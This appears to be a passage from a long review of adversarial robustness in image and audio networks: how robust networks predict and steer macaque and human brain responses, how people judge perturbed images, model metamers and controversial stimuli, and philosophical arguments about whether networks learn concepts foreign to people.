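$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\varepsilon}\big|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\big|\Big]$$

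A sensitivity of 1 means that an attack changes a response about as much as the response typically varies from one photograph to another. In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks changed the responses of units in the representation layer by more than ten times that amount. Sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex were about a tenth as sensitive as these units, but units in two networks adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites.

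The measurement probably understates how sensitive the neurons are, because the attack on the artificial units used their exact gradients while the attack on IT relied on an imperfect model. As that model improved between the second and the sixth day, the effect of the smallest perturbations (an ℓ2 length of 1) grew 2.7 times. Noise alone would make an average of absolute differences greater than zero, so Guo and colleagues counted a change as positive only if it went in the direction the model had predicted, and subtracted it otherwise.

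A perturbation of length 1 is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white. The neurons responded to perturbations of this size, but 50 people who compared original and perturbed images detected them 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Each site responds more to some ImageNet categories than to others, but somewhat larger perturbations could cancel this apparent preference. On average, a perturbation of about 4 was enough to make an image from a site's least-preferred category drive it as strongly as its preferred images did. At 10 (six or seven brightness steps per pixel value), such images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their preferred categories. The perturbed images usually didn't look like the preferred category, so a person would not have guessed why the site responded.

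Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems robust although its individual neurons are not. They suggested that either primate recognition is more fragile than people assume, or some unknown mechanism corrects the neurons' errors across the population or in a later brain area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, accepted the experiment but denied that there was a paradox. In their view, there would be a paradox only if IT coded an object's category in a few neurons. They assumed, though nobody had tested it, that the monkey still recognised the objects. If so, the category must be spread over many neurons, and fooling one of them means little. More generally, a system can be more or less robust than its parts.

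An attack's effect on single neurons can differ greatly from its effect on their combined response. If a later area sums the responses of 100 neurons that vary independently and equally, an attack that moves one neuron by a full standard deviation moves the sum by only a tenth of the sum's standard deviation. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker reverses the answer by shifting many weak features, each by an amount that a test of that feature alone would barely detect.

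The result undermines the argument that networks should copy IT because its neurons resist small perturbations. It doesn't show that monkeys are as easy to fool as networks, or that robust networks now match primate vision. Guo and colleagues had already listed error correction across the neural population as a possibility, and they do not seem to have published a reply to the comment.

Testing monkeys' behaviour with small perturbations would be more informative. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) had already reported image changes that altered both IT activity and monkeys' choices, but Guo and colleagues put the ℓ2 budgets at 21 to 43, large enough for people to see the changes clearly.

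### Steering neurons with robust networks

The same method can drive neurons into a state the experimenter chooses. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) fitted the same kind of robust ResNet-50 to a population of macaque IT sites, using 10,000 to 11,000 photographs, each shown twice. Perturbations computed on the model then changed the activity of the chosen sites, broadly as the model had predicted. This is a harder test of a model than prediction, because the model has to be right about images that nobody has recorded responses to.

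Prince and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one as models of face-selective patches of IT. They fitted both models to recorded responses to 800 photographs. Both predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well, so the team tested how well each model could control the responses. For the five most reliable sites, they altered ten photographs by following a model's gradient, producing 11 versions of each that should move the response in even steps from below its starting level to above it. They showed these images to the monkey the next day.

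| Images made with | Correlation of intended and measured response, monkey 1 | Monkey 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |

The robust model's images mostly altered the contours of faces, while the ordinary model's altered local textures such as hair and fur. A second test used images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other suppression. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses.

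A larger version of the study extends this result beyond one pair of networks. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, describes recordings from V3, V4 and IT in five macaques and models based on ten networks. All but AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs about equally well. Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently produced images that changed neural firing as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) likewise reports that, in the team's latest work, leading models looked equivalent until they were used to control neural firing.

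*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) found similar results with human brain scans, using models of the areas that respond to faces, places and bodies. An imperceptible change to an image could drastically shift an ordinary model's predicted response, and only robust models changed their predictions along directions that resembled the brain's.

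*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) uses linear regression to explain how a model can predict brain responses well but control them badly. Prediction depends on $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$, the product of the fitted weights and the image's features. Photographs vary very little in their finest detail, so a regression on photographs hardly constrains the weights for that detail, and those weights can be badly wrong without any loss of prediction accuracy. The errors do affect control, which moves the image along $\mathbf{w}$ itself.

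Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature with standard deviation 1, and the network also supplies a fine-detail feature with standard deviation 0.01. The correct weights on the two features are $(1, 0)$, but noise in the recordings leads the regression to estimate $(1, 5)$. On photographs, the predictions still correlate with the true response at 0.999. The experimenter then changes an image so that its features move one unit in the direction $(1, 5)$. The model predicts that the response will rise by 5.1, but it rises by only 0.2.

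The theory also explains the same team's odd finding that some models whose own images fail to drive neurons can still predict which of another model's images will succeed. In the example, if a better model changes the image only along the coarse feature, the faulty model predicts the neuron's response perfectly.

Goh and Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the same kind of direction. Adversarial training reduces a network's response to such directions, which would explain why robust networks steer neurons better. On this explanation, better control may come mainly from removing misleading fine detail, and the remaining features need not be the brain's own. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. Perturbations can carry over from a network to a brain when the two correspond only in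 part, so this transfer doesn't establish that they divide images into categories in the same way.

### The auditory cortex

The hidden difference between ordinary and robust networks also appears in models of hearing. Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, compared two versions of a network that recognises spoken words against background noise. One had ordinary training, and the other was trained to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of length 1 to the cochleagram, a picture of how a sound's energy is spread over pitch and time. Both predicted brain scans of 30 people listening to natural sounds about equally well, but this did little to distinguish them, because the two models made almost the same predictions.

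The team therefore synthesised sounds on which the models would disagree everywhere in the auditory cortex. For each voxel $i$ (a small block of brain tissue), with predictions $E^{S}_i$ from the standard model and $E^{R}_i$ from the robust one, they minimised

$$\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{cov}\big(E^{S}_i, E^{R}_i\big)^2 + \tfrac12\sum_{m\in\{S,R\}}\big(\mathrm{var}(E^{m}_i)-V_i\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term makes the predictions unrelated. The second keeps them varied by setting the target variance $V_i$ to five times that of natural sounds, because scanner noise would otherwise obscure the responses. The resulting sounds included speech-like tones, warbles and dense clouds of noise.

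The researchers then scanned six new people. On natural sounds, the models were again almost equally accurate. On the synthesised sounds, the standard model's accuracy fell almost to zero, while the robust model's was slightly higher than on natural sounds. The fuller version of the study, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2026), reports a substantial advantage for the robust model in every region tested.

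This is the clearest case in which robust training yields a better model of the brain, and it suggests why so many comparisons on natural images find no difference. It needn't conflict with Linsley and colleagues' finding, since they scored networks only on responses to photographs. Still, the auditory experiment compares only one pair of networks, on sounds that people don't hear in daily life. Beating a standard network on those sounds doesn't establish that a robust network accurately predicts IT's responses to ordinary photographs, and robust networks have shown no consistent advantage in predicting those responses.

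### Learning from bad viewing conditions

Adversarial training is an odd model of how animals develop robust vision, since no animal grows up among images optimised to fool it. Tong and Jang (2026), in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis*, a review in the *Annual Review of Vision Science*, propose that human vision becomes robust by learning from the difficult conditions people routinely meet, such as blur, noise and occlusion. Blur may be especially important because it removes local texture and leaves the overall shape. If they are right, networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust and more like people. They also conjecture that information about the three-dimensional shape of scenes would help further.

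The hypothesis concerns everyday degradation, so it does not predict robustness to worst-case perturbations. It would still fit the result of Guo and colleagues, because learning robustness from fog, dusk and poor focus would not have required a visual system to lose its sensitivity to a faint pattern computed for a single neuron.

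## Robust networks compared with human judgments

Recordings from neurons don't establish what an animal sees, and Lonnqvist and colleagues called for more behavioural tests in their comment on the IT experiments. Several groups have run such tests on people. They make images from a network's gradients or activations, ask people what the images show, and compare the answers with the network's.

### Perturbed images at a glance

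Given enough time, people rarely misread a photograph because of a small perturbation. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) limited viewing time in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, then flashed ten random high-contrast patterns to cut short further processing. Participants had to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

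As with IT neurons, the team could not compute gradients for human vision, so they relied on perturbations transferring from networks to people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, with an input layer added to each to imitate the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. The ℓ∞ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual budget for ImageNet. People could see the perturbations, but with unlimited time they generally still recognised the original object.

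As a control, the team turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept their size and texture but meant they no longer lined up with the photograph. The upright perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against two networks not used to make them. The inverted ones changed those networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

People made more mistakes on the attacked photographs than on the originals or the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over the control in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, which describes an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and apparently the same data.

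The perturbations could have caused the extra mistakes simply by covering up useful parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed people objects from neither class, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", and made them choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of classes, people chose the attacker's class more than half the time, although the bias was reliable only in their quicker responses. This is better evidence that the perturbations mean something to people. Covering-up may still explain some of the mistakes, because 50 people who could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked misclassified 13.5% of the attacked photographs, compared with 8.9% of the controls.

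### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) ran eight experiments in which a total of 1,800 participants guessed what a machine had called an image. Five used fooling images, which look like abstract patterns or television static but are confidently assigned by a network to a class such as "bagel". The others used altered handwritten digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces.

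| Task | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images: the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images: the network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
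| Static-like images: match one of eight to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone emphasised how many participants beat chance, and concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average agreement was much less impressive. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with at least two matches, and half of those with exactly one, as agreeing with the network. By that measure, 45% of people guessing at random would have counted. None of the 335 people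 in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depended on. In the first, 100 people saw ten fooling images and chose between the network's label and three random ones. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. Another 100 people chose from labels that all shared some obvious feature with the image, and they picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For example, a network labelled an image of a bright orange curve "volcano", but the curve could equally suggest a lighter, a missile or a table lamp.

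Agreement also depended on the image. When the team used the fooling images that other people had rated least like their class, agreement fell below chance. They also made new static-like images to fool two ImageNet networks, and people did not match the networks above chance on any of them. Agreement was no better for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks. When the other labels were plausible, people chose the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

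The researchers chose the rival labels and the worst images to make the task hard, so these scores aren't typical either. But they do show that people were mostly matching colours and simple shapes to a short list of labels. Zhou and Firestone had allowed for something like this. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one, and pointed out that a classifier can't make that distinction. They also doubted that people could decipher the faint perturbations of ordinary attacks.

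### Faint perturbations with unlimited time

If someone sees a faintly perturbed photograph of an omelette and has to name it, they will say "omelette", and any smaller influence of the perturbation will stay hidden. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions contained the same object, so the object itself could not determine the choice. Participants could look for as long as they wanted. The ℓ∞ budgets ran from 2/255 to 16/255, and the team ran the test in three ways:

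- 389 people compared a version that networks found more typical of its true class with one they found less typical.
- 396 people compared a version perturbed towards another class with a version that had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- 389 people compared versions perturbed towards two different classes, and the question alternated between those classes.

In each case, people preferred the same version as the networks about 53 to 57 percent of the time. The third design is the most convincing because the pair of images stayed the same while the right answer changed with the question, so participants could not succeed just by picking the sharper or more distorted picture.

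The effect is weak, however. At 2/255 in the third design, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbation matched it 85.3% of the time. If the perturbation determines some choices and the rest are coin flips, it determines about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. Even at 16/255, people rarely named the wrong class when they saw a single perturbed image.

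These patterns do have some influence on people, but detecting it takes hundreds of participants and an unusual question. The influence also depends on the kind of network. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from a transformer with ones from a convolutional network, and chose the transformer's as more like the target class 60 to 63% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely.

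### Perturbations from robust networks

The gradients of robust networks also follow edges, so perturbations made with these networks should affect people more than those made with ordinary networks. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested this prediction with 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and participants then assigned it to one of the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations came from four ResNet-50s, one trained normally and three trained adversarially at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

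Most of the results concern perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30. A perturbation of that length can change every pixel value by about 20 of its 255 brightness steps, so people can see it. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The limit is 30 because people still recognise objects under random noise of that length, and researchers had assumed that no other perturbation within the limit would change people's answers.

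Perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect on people. At a length of 30, perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3 stopped people from giving the original class on about 90% of trials. When the team aimed the perturbation at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a photograph of the target class, limited to the same length, did not raise the rate. Perturbations had to be roughly twice as large to disrupt people as much as they disrupted a second robust network.

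The effect did not depend much on the starting image. People chose the target class 55% of the time for images collected from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time for random noise. Varying the display time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so this effect differs from the one Elsayed and colleagues found with brief glimpses.

These people may not have been making mistakes, since a strong attack on a robust network can turn a picture into one of another class. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the networks than about human error. A robust network's gradients lead, among all modest changes to an image, to ones that alter what people see. The network trained at a budget of 1 worked less well than the one trained at 3, and networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were significantly weaker at steering people towards a chosen class.

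### Model metamers

In the studies so far, researchers changed an image and tested whether people's answers changed with the network's. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) instead tests whether people's answers stay the same when the network's activations barely change. It uses model metamers, which are artificial inputs that a network represents almost exactly as it represents a given natural input.

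The method is much like the inversion that Engstrom and colleagues used, but it starts from random noise and can match the activations of any layer. Each layer depends only on the one before, so all later layers then match too, including the network's answer. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than two random images' activations match each other, and if the network assigned the metamer and the photograph to the same class. In each visual experiment, 20 to 23 people then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

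For ten networks with various designs and training sets, people recognised metamers from the early layers but did little better than guessing on metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Networks trained without labels and networks trained on Stylized-ImageNet gave similar results, so the networks' preference for texture doesn't explain why people failed to recognise the late metamers.

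Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in every version the team tried, while training with random noise of the same size did not. Even so, people recognised late-layer metamers from robust networks less well than natural photographs. The improvement was not inevitable, because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore but does not directly discourage it from ignoring changes that matter to people. For example, a network that labelled every picture a dog would be perfectly robust, but its metamers would be useless.

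A network's robustness was a poor guide to how recognisable its metamers were. Across 26 networks the two were correlated (0.73), but mostly because adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had filters that remove fine detail before the network shrinks its activations, and the other had the V1 front end of the VOneNets. People recognised the first network's metamers much more easily. Adversarial training therefore seems to make metamers more recognisable through something other than the robustness it produces.

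The researchers then showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of an ordinary network, just as people did, and did better on those from robust networks. Across 219 layers from the networks, the metamers people recognised were largely the ones other networks recognised. Many of a network's differences from people are therefore specific to that network, and adversarial training removes some of them. Experiments on networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results.

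People might have such peculiarities too, but nobody can make metamers of a person without access to that person's neural responses. Feather and colleagues argued that recognition systems need not have these peculiarities, since changes to training and design reduce them. This makes it plausible, but does not show, that people have fewer of them.

### Robust networks against one another

If the remaining errors differ from network to network, images chosen to expose a specific network's errors should be a harder test than ordinary photographs. A controversial stimulus is an image optimised so that two models confidently assign it to different classes, which means at least one of them must disagree with people.

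Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in 2020 with networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues reported that people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images often showed nothing people could recognise. Such images show a difference between networks and people, but not where each would draw the line between two kinds of object.

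Reznik and colleagues therefore searched for images in a way that kept them object-like. They used BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjusted those numbers instead of the pixels. For two classifiers $f_\theta$ and $f_\phi$ and two classes $A$ and $B$, the search minimised

$$-\log f_\theta(A\mid x) - \log f_\phi(B\mid x),$$

which is small when the first classifier is sure that the image $x$ shows $A$ and the second is sure that it shows $B$. The search used only the classifiers' outputs, so misleading gradients could not affect it.

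The team used four leading robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, all trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They covered every pairing of the four and every ordered pair of eight classes, such as lion, race car and container ship. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination, 1,008 in total. Sixty people judged 168 images each, so ten people judged every image. For each image, they chose between the two classifiers' answers and rated their confidence.

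| Predictor of a participant's choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images made to split them from another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images made to split two others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Seventeen other robust classifiers, average | 67.3% |
| Another single participant, average | 81.3% |
| The majority of the other nine participants | 85.0% to 86.8% |

The method partly determined the scores in the first row because participants could only pick one of the two classifiers' answers. Every choice agreed with exactly one classifier, so each pair's scores on their shared images add up to 100%, and the four classifiers' scores must average 50%.

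No classifier was clearly closer to people than its rivals. Even the most uneven pair split people's agreement 57.9% to 42.1%, which could be chance. If one classifier had drawn its category boundaries where people draw theirs, people would nearly always have sided with it against the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated this by generating answers from each classifier's predictions in turn, with as much variation as real participants showed. The classifier that had supplied the answers scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

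People mostly agreed with one another, so unclear images can't explain the classifiers' disagreement with them. Even on images that all ten participants classified alike, the four classifiers matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When the researchers took confidence into account, they found a little agreement, with the two convolutional networks scoring 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, significantly above zero.

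The 17 other classifiers were not used to make the images, so nothing forced their average towards 50%. They agreed with people more often than chance, but 14 points less than people agreed with one another. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the team had searched for images on which robust classifiers disagreed and could not do the same for people. The study also included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't measure how much adversarial training helps.

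### Why the positive and negative results fit together

Perturbations computed on a robust network can change people's judgments even if the network draws its boundaries in the wrong place. Suppose images vary along a line from 0 (clearly a dog) to 1 (clearly a lion). People switch from "dog" to "lion" at 0.5, one network switches at 0.2 and another at 0.8. A perturbation that moves an image from one end to the other changes the label given by people and both networks, so such a perturbation computed on either network would affect people too.

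But the two networks disagree about every image between 0.2 and 0.8. If the images are spread evenly, people agree with each network on half of them. A third network that switches at 0.3 agrees with people on two-thirds of them. This example reproduces the pattern in the data, but real category boundaries are surfaces in a high-dimensional space and can differ in far more complicated ways.

Reznik and colleagues attribute the mismatch to adversarial training, which controls a network's answers within a small distance of the training photographs but does not directly control its answers to images further away, such as the ones BigGAN produced. The result of Golan and colleagues is consistent with the mismatch, because it shows only that robust networks were closer to people than ordinary ones were. The choice of norm may also matter. Gaziv and colleagues got their strongest effects from networks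 trained against ℓ2 attacks, while Reznik and colleagues tested only networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, so other kinds of robustness might give better agreement.

### Robustness and alignment scores

Among the 17 classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people more often. A broader study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), compared the scores of 118 models from Brain-Score on its 106 benchmarks with their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and found at most a weak link. The benchmarks cover brain recordings, human behaviour and engineering tasks such as recognising distorted images.

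The average score on the behavioural benchmarks explained 7.1% of the variation in robust accuracy at the smallest ℓ∞ budget, 0.25/255, and had no significant relationship with it at 0.5/255 or 1/255. Scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with robustness at the two larger budgets. The average score for brain recordings explained up to 13% of the variation, and the average score for engineering tasks explained up to 27%.

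A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better than these averages, including responses in V1 and V2 to images of natural textures, and tests of whether a model classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues computed over 300 correlations, so some strong ones could have arisen by chance. A correlation across models also doesn't show that a preference for shape makes a network robust, and networks that learn shape from stylised images gain little robustness.

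The budgets were also small, with the largest a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Hoak and colleagues chose them to separate the models' scores, because ordinary networks would all score close to zero at the usual budget. They left out all seven VOneNets because AutoAttack would not run on them, and suggested that earlier tests may have overestimated those networks' robustness. The study is therefore better evidence about differences in resistance to very weak attacks than about the highly robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested.

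## Do networks learn concepts foreign to people?

Ordinary image classifiers respond to patterns that people can't see, and even the leading robust classifiers disagree with people about where one kind of object ends and another begins. Some researchers have concluded that networks learn concepts foreign to us. Their argument has four steps:

1. An ordinary classifier's answers depend partly on patterns that people cannot see.
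2. Those patterns really do predict the labels of new photographs.
3. The classifier therefore sorts images by concepts that are not human ones.
4. Any explanation of the classifier in human terms therefore misdescribes it.

The relabelled-image experiments are good evidence for the first two steps, at least for photographs like those in the training set. The other two steps need more evidence than those experiments provide.

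Ilyas and colleagues made a version of this argument in 2019, though about features rather than concepts. Standard training doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over other equally predictive features. People add the requirement that tiny pixel changes must not alter the answer, because they don't notice such changes themselves. Ilyas and colleagues therefore called adversarial examples a "fundamentally human phenomenon". In the *Distill* exchange, Engstrom and colleagues described the focus of their work as human-alignment.

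Late in 2019, a contributor to the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, argued that classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples are wrong only relative to human perception, not in an absolute sense. This seems half right. If someone perturbs a photograph of a dog and a network answers "frog", the answer is wrong about the animal that was photographed, regardless of who is looking. But the changes we expect a classifier to ignore do depend on people. Such answers can also be wrong by standards other than human perception. For example, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that don't transfer, so other networks of the same design disagree with the attacked network.

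### Foreign evidence for familiar categories

The third step moves from patterns to concepts, but a network can use patterns foreign to people without learning foreign concepts. A bank teller may check notes by feel while a machine checks them under ultraviolet light for marks the teller can't see, but both are checking for forgeries. A CIFAR-10 classifier likewise learns ten categories that people chose, from labels that people assigned. On this view, non-robust features are patterns foreign to people that the classifier uses to recognize familiar categories.

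One can object that a concept is more than a label, because it also determines which things the label applies to. An ordinary network matches the human labels on about 95% of CIFAR-10 test photographs, but it also classifies a vast number of slightly altered dog photographs as frogs. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, an essay on AI safety, describes training a classifier as an attempt to copy a function in the human brain into a machine. The copy matches extremely well on average, and random search would practically never find a mismatch, yet enormously many exist. The network's concept of a frog is therefore close to ours on test photographs but very different across all possible images.

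A forger who used the right ultraviolet ink would fool a machine that checks banknotes for it, but perhaps not a bank teller. We would say that the machine has a poor test for forgery, not a concept of its own, because we know what its designers wanted it to detect. But we could say that a network trained to recognise frogs has a poor test for frogs, based on what its trainers intended, or that it has a strange category, based on its own responses. The experiments don't favour either description.

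Fragile features are also not necessarily foreign to people. The abstract of Ilyas and colleagues' paper describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", but the paper's definition requires only brittleness. Springer and colleagues proposed that a feature can be fragile because it responds to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose. In that case, the pattern is familiar but too faint to notice.

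Superposition can also make a network with ordinary concepts behave strangely. If a network stores "fur" and "wheel" in overlapping directions, an attacker can activate its fur feature without adding any fur. Each feature might match a human concept, and the odd answer would come from the overlap. This is the most plausible form of the view that adversarial examples are bugs, since it explains why they are so common and why larger networks still have them.

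Deep, narrow networks have turned out to be more robust than shallow, wide ones of comparable size and accuracy. Sceptics count this against the theory that superposition explains adversarial vulnerability, because a narrow layer has to hold its information in fewer neurons and so should have more superposition. A defender can reply that networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition, so the theory doesn't predict a difference in robustness.

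### Acuity or understanding

The philosopher Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, writes that people might miss a predictive pattern because their eyes are not sharp enough or because their minds cannot grasp a pattern spread over a whole image. Buckner compares this possible gap between people and networks to a difference in colour vision. Many animals have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell, which lets them see strong contrasts in bird plumage that looks plain to most people.

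The limits of human eyesight are the lesser obstacle to understanding what a network has learned. If a bird's plumage has contrast that people can't see, a camera could record it and print it in visible colours, and people could describe it without any new concept. The photographs from which Yin and colleagues removed all but the finest detail are partly like this, since they look blank until someone turns up the contrast.

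The perturbations that fool ordinary networks mostly fail that test, because they usually still look like static when amplified. There is also some evidence that limited visual acuity doesn't fully explain why people and networks respond differently. The faintest perturbations that Veerabadran and colleagues used did influence people, so the eye could register them, but they influenced networks far more.

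People can understand a pattern that they cannot see, though, as the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues shows. Each weak feature in that task leans towards the correct label too slightly for anyone to see, but the instruction "add up the readings and check the sign" is enough to explain the feature that an attacker exploits.

The perturbations that Kumano and colleagues analysed are also unrecognisable but easy to describe, because they are blends of all the training images. So people can understand some features that they cannot see. It is unknown whether the fragile features of a real ResNet have descriptions anywhere near that short.

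### Goodman's riddle

The second step of the argument also has a gap, because a pattern can predict the labels in a dataset without being a reliable sign of frogs. Buckner connects this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some time $t$ or blue after it. Suppose that $t$ is the start of the year 2100. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours from 2100 onwards.

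We can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since green can be defined that way too. If "bleen" means blue before $t$ or green after it, then green means "grue before $t$ and bleen afterwards". Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices, possibly by historical accident. W. V. Quine, by contrast, argued that we have some reason to trust our sense of which things are alike, because evolution shaped it and tracking those similarities helped our ancestors to survive.

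Buckner points out that this reassurance doesn't extend to non-robust features, because our sense of similarity misses them. But it doesn't count against them either. Quine thought our inherited sense of similarity was a starting point that mature sciences gradually discard in favour of the properties in their most successful theories. If a science made better predictions with features that only a network can detect, a follower of Quine would have little reason to reject them.

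Nakkiran's objection to the formal definition of a feature is a version of the same riddle. His feature, which matches a square's brightness on every image the data source can produce and reverses it on all others, is analogous to grue. No amount of test data from that source can distinguish it from plain brightness, so good predictions on a test set don't show which of the two a network has learned.

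For a classifier, the time $t$ corresponds to a change to a new camera or a new source of photographs. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on wrongly labelled images recognised photographs in CIFAR-10.1, but its collectors designed that test set to resemble CIFAR-10. A correlation can hold throughout a dataset and its test set and still disappear elsewhere. "Fragile" describes such a correlation better than the usual word "superficial", because the correlation is real within the dataset.

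Visible patterns, such as the green backgrounds that a network may associate with frogs, carry the same risk. No feature can safely be assumed to be a real property of frogs just because it predicts the label in one dataset. If the feature is visible, people can at least guess the conditions under which it would stop predicting the label.

### Signal, noise and artefacts

Buckner thinks the debate over non-robust features has considered only two options, noise and signal. The relabelled-image experiments show that many of these features are not noise. But they could still be artefacts, meaning patterns that arise from an interaction between the world and the method of processing it, rather than properties of the photographed objects.

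For example, a lens flare carries information about a light source's position and brightness, but its shape depends as much on the lens as on the light. Buckner describes another example from a period of research in Germany, when sunlight flickering through the trees on one cycling route reliably gave Buckner a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads slowly across the field of vision. Buckner had no other visual migraines during that time, so the aura perfectly predicted that stretch of forest, even though it was not a property of the forest.

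An example closer to machine learning is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a signal with a sudden jump is approximated by a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but no finite number removes it. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the jump is, but the height it gives for the signal is wrong by about 9% of the jump's size. Someone who knows this can safely use the overshoot to locate the jump and ignore it when estimating the signal's height.

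Neural networks produce artefacts too. Early image generators often left a faint checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced it to the spacing used in one operation, combined with properties of the data, and found ways to reduce it. Buckner suggests that the last layers of a classifier might similarly contain artefacts that predict labels, and that nobody yet has a theory for identifying them.

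Some later theory fits this suggestion well. A very wide network behaves approximately like a kernel machine, a simpler method that classifies an image by its similarity to the training images. Using only the dataset and this similarity measure, theorists have extracted features that are useful but meaningless to people, without training a network. The similarity measure comes from the network's design, so these features depend on both the data and the design.

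Buckner stopped short of calling non-robust features artefacts. At the frontier of a science, nobody knows the right answers in advance, so people's failure to recognise a pattern doesn't show that it is an artefact. Whether something is an artefact also depends on the purpose. The director J.J. Abrams, for example, deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, so the flares are part of the picture. Buckner proposed three ways to make progress, and each can be applied to results in this field.

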